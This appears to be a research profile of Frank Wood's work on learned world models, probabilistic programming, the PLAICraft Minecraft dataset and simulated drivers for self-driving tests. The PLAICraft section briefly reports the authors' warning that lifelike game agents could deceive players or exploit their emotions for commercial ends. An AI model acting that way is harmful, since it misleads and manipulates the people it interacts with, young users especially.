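Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system, is good evidence that a machine can learn its own model of a world. It was the first AI to collect diamonds in Minecraft without seeing anybody play. Collecting them requires a long chain of steps, from felling a tree to making an iron pickaxe and digging deep underground. Dreamer's developers reported the result in a preprint in January 2023 and published it in *Nature* in April 2025. Dreamer was not given the rules of the game. As Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025) explains, it learned a neural world model from its own play, then used the model to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one.

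Danijar Hafner's team gave Dreamer a reward for each of twelve steps on the way to a diamond, so people had specified the steps even though they hadn't described the game world. Dreamer also needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, according to Scientific American, while an expert needs 20 to 30 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because the expert has already learned the game. Still, nine days of mistakes would do much more damage with a real robot than in Minecraft.

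More recent work does without rewards. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Mirror, which has no connection with Wood's group despite the name. A video model generates footage of a task being done successfully. The agent predicts which actions would produce that footage, tries them, and trains on what actually happened. Ryu and colleagues report that, without using recorded human actions, Mirror beats the leading methods of learning from observation on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

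Dreamer supports the first step of Wood's argument, that intelligent behaviour depends on a model of how the world produces what we see, because it plans with such a model. It weakens the second step, in which people supply the model as a program. Written models still have an advantage where experts already have a good one, as with Sherpa, or where someone needs to change the model quickly, as when one extra line lets it handle rotated CAPTCHA letters. A learned model would normally need new examples to make that kind of change.

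A fair test would give two agents the same task and the same budget, counting both programmers' time and computing time. One agent would plan with a hand-written simulator and the other with a learned model. The testers would then change the rules, for example by making wood burn faster, and see which agent needed less programming and computing time to recover. If the learned model did better even in worlds that experts understand well, the case for writing models by hand would be weak.

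### Whether reliable uncertainty needs explicit probability

A probabilistic program produces a posterior, which includes a measure of uncertainty, while a chatbot's text may sound equally confident whether its answer is well supported or a guess. If explicit probability were the only way to fix this, there would be a strong case for including Wood's approach in any trustworthy general AI.

The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact, and the models differ widely. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If one guesses wrongly on half of the remaining 60 and the other on 5% of them, the first gives 30 wrong answers and the second gives 3. Leading models are all large neural networks, so the differences between them suggest that developers can make such a network admit ignorance more often without writing a probabilistic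 program of the facts.

But the measure is limited, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect zero. Declining to answer also gives less information than a posterior, which can show that the water is probably between 24 and 26 degrees. Someone deciding whether to act on a 70% or a 95% chance needs those numbers to be right.

Explicit probability doesn't guarantee that either. In the earlier worked example, a reading of 6 gave a posterior mean of 3. If the instrument reads 3 units too high and the programmer doesn't know, the correct mean is 1.5, but the program still reports 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The estimate is off by about two standard deviations, and nothing in the output shows the error.

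The important measure is calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers a system rates at 70% should be right. Researchers could compare a probabilistic program with a neural network on the same problem, first on familiar data and then on data that break the program's assumptions. Wood's case would be much stronger if the program stayed better calibrated than the network in the second test. It may well not, since a wrong model also hurt the CAPTCHA system's performance on real images.

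### Whether general AI needs embodied data

Wood and his colleagues complain that most current agents are disembodied, acting through text and software commands instead of in real time. They present PLAICraft as a path to "truly embodied" AI, which is a narrower claim than that general AI needs data like PLAICraft's. But the group's research has clearly moved toward this kind of data, so it matters whether general AI needs it.

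Results in mathematics suggest that deep learning can get very far without a body. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, a gold-medal score. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Human mathematicians may draw on their experience of space and movement, but these models either got a substitute from their training data or managed without one.

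This result and the agents' failure to press A don't measure the same thing, though the agents look weak by comparison. The agents were small open models, and He and colleagues didn't test the systems that do the mathematics. An Olympiad contestant has four and a half hours for three problems, and graders can tell whether each proof is right, whereas a player in a shared world has to respond within a second or so and often gets no clear verdict. Skill at one task may therefore be a poor guide to skill at the other.

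If general AI is defined as AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can, it must eventually be able to act in the world, for example to cook a meal or repair a pipe. But that definition doesn't determine how much recorded action it has to learn from. A model that has learned broadly from text and video might need only a few hours of practice with a new body.

PLAICraft could help measure this, and He and colleagues propose using it to study scaling laws for embodied agents. Researchers could take a leading model, train copies of it on 0, 50, 500 and 5,000 hours of the recordings, and test them on new tasks in Minecraft and then on a robot. If the copy trained on 50 hours did nearly as well as the one trained on 5,000, large collections of embodied data would look unnecessary. If the scores kept climbing, that would support the group's decision to record people, but it would also mean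 that their approach relies on scaling.

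## What he has said about safety, regulation and risk

Wood has made no known public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction, on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), on a pause in AI development or on AI law. His home page, CV, slides, abstracts and 2022 interview don't address these subjects. A recording could still contain such a statement, most likely one of the Robson Square panel, because audiences at events about the next decade of AI tend to ask about its dangers.

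In the interview with UBC Computer Science, Wood mentions jobs only when discussing his Mechanical Turk test, and he doesn't say whether he is worried by the collapse in pay that the test assumes.

### Open letters and lists of experts

Wood probably did not sign *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 open letter by Kerr, Bengio and colleagues that asked Canada's prime minister to support a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. More than 650 people signed it, but it was written on behalf of Canada's AI researchers, and Wood was still at Oxford, five months away from joining UBC.

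Three later letters deal with AI more generally. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and has 31,810 signatures. The institute's 2025 statement, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement (2023) ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Logic reported more than 350 signatories in *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of risk of extinction from AI*.

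Whether Wood signed any of the four is unconfirmed. Other people share his name, so a "Frank Wood" among 134,015 signatures would be weak evidence unless UBC or Inverted AI were listed beside it. On the pause letter, even a matching affiliation would need checking, because the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that some people were "incorrectly and maliciously" added before the official launch. The institute then tightened its process.

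At least one of his UBC colleagues, Jeff Clune, has taken a public position. He was among more than 20 academics who signed a letter about harms ranging from inequality to humans losing control of AI, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

UBC also sends journalists lists of staff who can comment on the news. UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026) listed twelve people in June, and its *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026) listed five in September, after a former Anthropic employee claimed that AI developers think their models could threaten all human life by 2030. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who moderated the Robson Square panel, is on both lists, but Wood is on neither. The lists show only whom the press office offered that day, and Wood could be missing because he was busy, wasn't asked or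 dislikes interviews.

### The group's vision and its Minecraft players

On its website, PLAI declares a vision of "safe and reliable generative AI that humanity can trust". This is an institution's wording, and it doesn't specify a danger or a remedy. "Safe" could cover anything from bad medical advice to loss of control over AI, and the group's recent research posts don't clarify the meaning.

Wood and his colleagues are more specific in an appendix to the PLAICraft paper, on which he is the last of six authors. They warn that players may be unable to tell artificial teammates from human ones, and that convincing agents could then deceive people or exploit their emotions for commercial ends, with younger users most exposed. They add that agents may displace people who work in virtual economies. They call "careful governance, transparency, and participatory design" essential as such agents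 enter play and work.

This passage is the closest Wood is known to have come to endorsing regulation, though it is not very close. "Governance" could mean a law, a company policy or the rules of a game server, and the appendix contains no proposal for any of them. As a co-author, Wood presumably accepts the passage, but he may not have written any of it.

In September 2023, PLAI announced that UBC's Behavioural Research Ethics Board had approved the project in its "minimal risk" category. In Canadian research ethics, this means that participants face no more risk than in everyday life. The board assessed the risk to people who play Minecraft while a computer records them, not whether human-level agents trained on the recordings would be safe.

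The main risk to players is to their privacy. The system keeps the microphone on, and the team encourages players to talk. Software transcribes the speech during play, and a language model rates the conversations so that players who talk more and better earn extra time to play alone. The recording covers only the Minecraft window, and the session ends if the player leaves that window. Players or their guardians consent, and the team removes reasonably identifiable details. The project went through an institutional privacy review and obtained consent for releasing the data. Moderators watch the server around the clock and ban people who misbehave.

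He and his colleagues concede that voices make full anonymity difficult. A friend could recognise a voice in a released recording even with the player's name removed, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.

### Testing self-driving cars with simulated people

Most of Wood's work on safety is about cars. In the 2022 interview he cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, for the claim that fully verifying each new release of self-driving software would take 16 billion km of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need about 450 years.

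A rough calculation gives a number of that size. In the United States, about one person dies for every 160 million km driven. The relative random error in a count shrinks in proportion to the square root of the count, so measuring a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires data on about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2), or about 15 billion km of driving. Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes less driving, but a developer would still have to start again with each release.

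Wood concludes that "simulation is the only answer". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because Inverted AI sells simulation, but the arithmetic does show that road tests alone can't prove a low death rate for each release.

The easiest way to add other road users to a driving simulation is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers can't react. If the car under test brakes where the original car didn't, the recorded car behind may hit it. Popular simulators such as CARLA typically use simple rules instead, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Simulated drivers that follow these rules do react, but often not as people would.

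Inverted AI trains its simulated drivers on video. In Digital Engineering 24/7, Wood, as the company's chief executive, says its models rest on "massive quantities of video data". A network takes in the recent scene and gives a probability distribution over what a driver might do next. The simulator draws one action for each driver, moves everybody forward a fraction of a second and repeats. Drawing at random matters because people drive differently. A model that always chose the most likely action would produce only typical drivers, and a self-driving car also has to cope with unusual ones.

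Real traffic is mostly uneventful, though, so a faithful simulator would spend most of its time on boring journeys. Researchers have several ways of finding dangerous moments sooner. A University of Michigan team removed the long stretches of ordinary driving from its training data and kept moments such as another driver running a red light (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Another way is to have an algorithm search for behaviour that makes the tested car crash. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, object that this often produces behaviour no real driver would show. They train a network to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones that still resemble real traffic.

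Inverted AI has partnered with Foretellix, a maker of testing software, since November 2025. Foretellix (2025) announced that it would combine its tools for specifying scenarios with the learned drivers from Inverted AI. A tester could, for example, specify a car cutting in at a junction and let the learned drivers respond. The announcement is marketing, and it doesn't show how many faults the combination finds.

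Tests like these find faults quickly, but they don't directly give a crash rate. If red-light running is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash it causes should count as a thousandth of one. Inference compilation uses the same kind of weighting to correct its guesses.

### Critic Sequential Monte Carlo

Learned drivers collide far too often. This spoils a test, because the tester can't tell whether the self-driving car made a mistake or a simulated driver did something no human would. *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues, 2022), which Wood co-authored, presents a method meant to remove these collisions while keeping the driving humanlike.

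Ordinary sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps the most promising copies of a simulation, does badly here because every copy looks equally good until a collision, and by then all of them may be going too fast to stop. The new method adds a critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to trouble later. Wood calls it "a sort of a back-seat driver". Each time step has four stages.

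1. Each copy draws many possible actions (128 in the driving tests) from the learned model of human driving.
2. The critic gives each action a score Q, and the action gets a weight of e^Q.
3. The method picks a few actions at random in proportion to their weights and drops the rest.
4. Only then does the simulator work out what happens next. The method corrects the weights by e^(r−Q), where r is 0 if all is well and a large negative number after a collision.

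With the correction, a poor critic makes the method less efficient but doesn't change the answer the method approaches as the number of copies grows. The critic learns to make an action's Q equal r plus the logarithm of the average of e^Q over the driver's possible next actions. With a severe penalty for collisions, e^Q is roughly the probability of avoiding a collision if the driver continues as usual.

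Suppose a learned driver nearing a queue keeps its speed 95% of the time and brakes 5% of the time. Keeping speed gives a 10% chance of avoiding a crash, and braking gives 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gives weights of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for keeping speed and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for braking, so the method brakes 32% of the time instead of 5%. It does this at every step, which gives the driver more chances to brake. Drawing many candidate actions also makes it more likely that braking is among them. If five copies drew one action each, there would be a 77% chance that none of them drew braking, but if they drew 128 each, at least one draw would almost certainly be braking.

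Lioutas and colleagues tested the method on recorded traffic from four sites. The method controlled one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Site | Learned driver alone | Up to five attempts | Earlier method with a critic | Critic Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lanes, Germany | 2.52 | 1.76 | 2.19 | 1.03 |
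| Intersection, US | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Roundabout, US | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Roundabout, Germany | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The method removed 59% of collisions at the merge and 86% to 90% elsewhere. When it had to choose each action without simulating ahead, it still removed 45% to 69%. Retrying up to five times after a crash also worked surprisingly well, but the method had 41% to 62% fewer collisions than that baseline. It also made the simulation somewhat less realistic, increasing the distance between simulated and real paths by 1% to 14%, while retrying hardly changed that distance.

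Retrying fails when safe runs are very rare. In a toy game with three pursuers, the failure rate was still 78% with 1,000 attempts, but Critic Sequential Monte Carlo reduced it to 2%.

In July 2022 Wood said the critic algorithm was "getting close to being perfect". The figures don't support that if "perfect" means as safe as a human driver. The runs seem to have lasted about three seconds each, so even the best rate in the table is one collision in roughly 75 minutes of driving, and the rate at the German merge is one in five minutes. People crash far less often than that, though these are busy places, and the replayed cars may have caused some of the collisions because they couldn't brake or swerve.

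### Whether simulated roads match real ones

The main objection to this is that a test is only as good as the simulator's match to real roads. If real pedestrians are twice as likely as simulated ones to step out without looking, the estimated crash rate will be too low, and simulating another billion kilometres will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), simulations often leave out essential details of the real world, and models trained on stand-ins for crashes fail on rare events. Lioutas and colleagues warn that using their method to plan in the real world depends crucially on how faithful the world model is.

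The usual reply is that developers can measure the mismatch and reduce it. They can start a simulation from a recorded scene, let the learned drivers take over and compare the result with what people did. *MixSim* (2023) describes a system that works out each driver's route from a recording, then has a learned driver follow that route while remaining free to react. In tests on city and highway traffic, it reproduced the recorded scenes more accurately than the rival methods.

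This is a good reply for ordinary traffic, where recordings are plentiful. It is much weaker for fatal crashes, because they are so rare that road testing is impractical and there are few recordings to check the simulator against. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. Engineers can check a simulated crash by reproducing it on a test track, but a billion simulated kilometres without a death are convincing only to the extent that the simulated people on the road behave like real ones.
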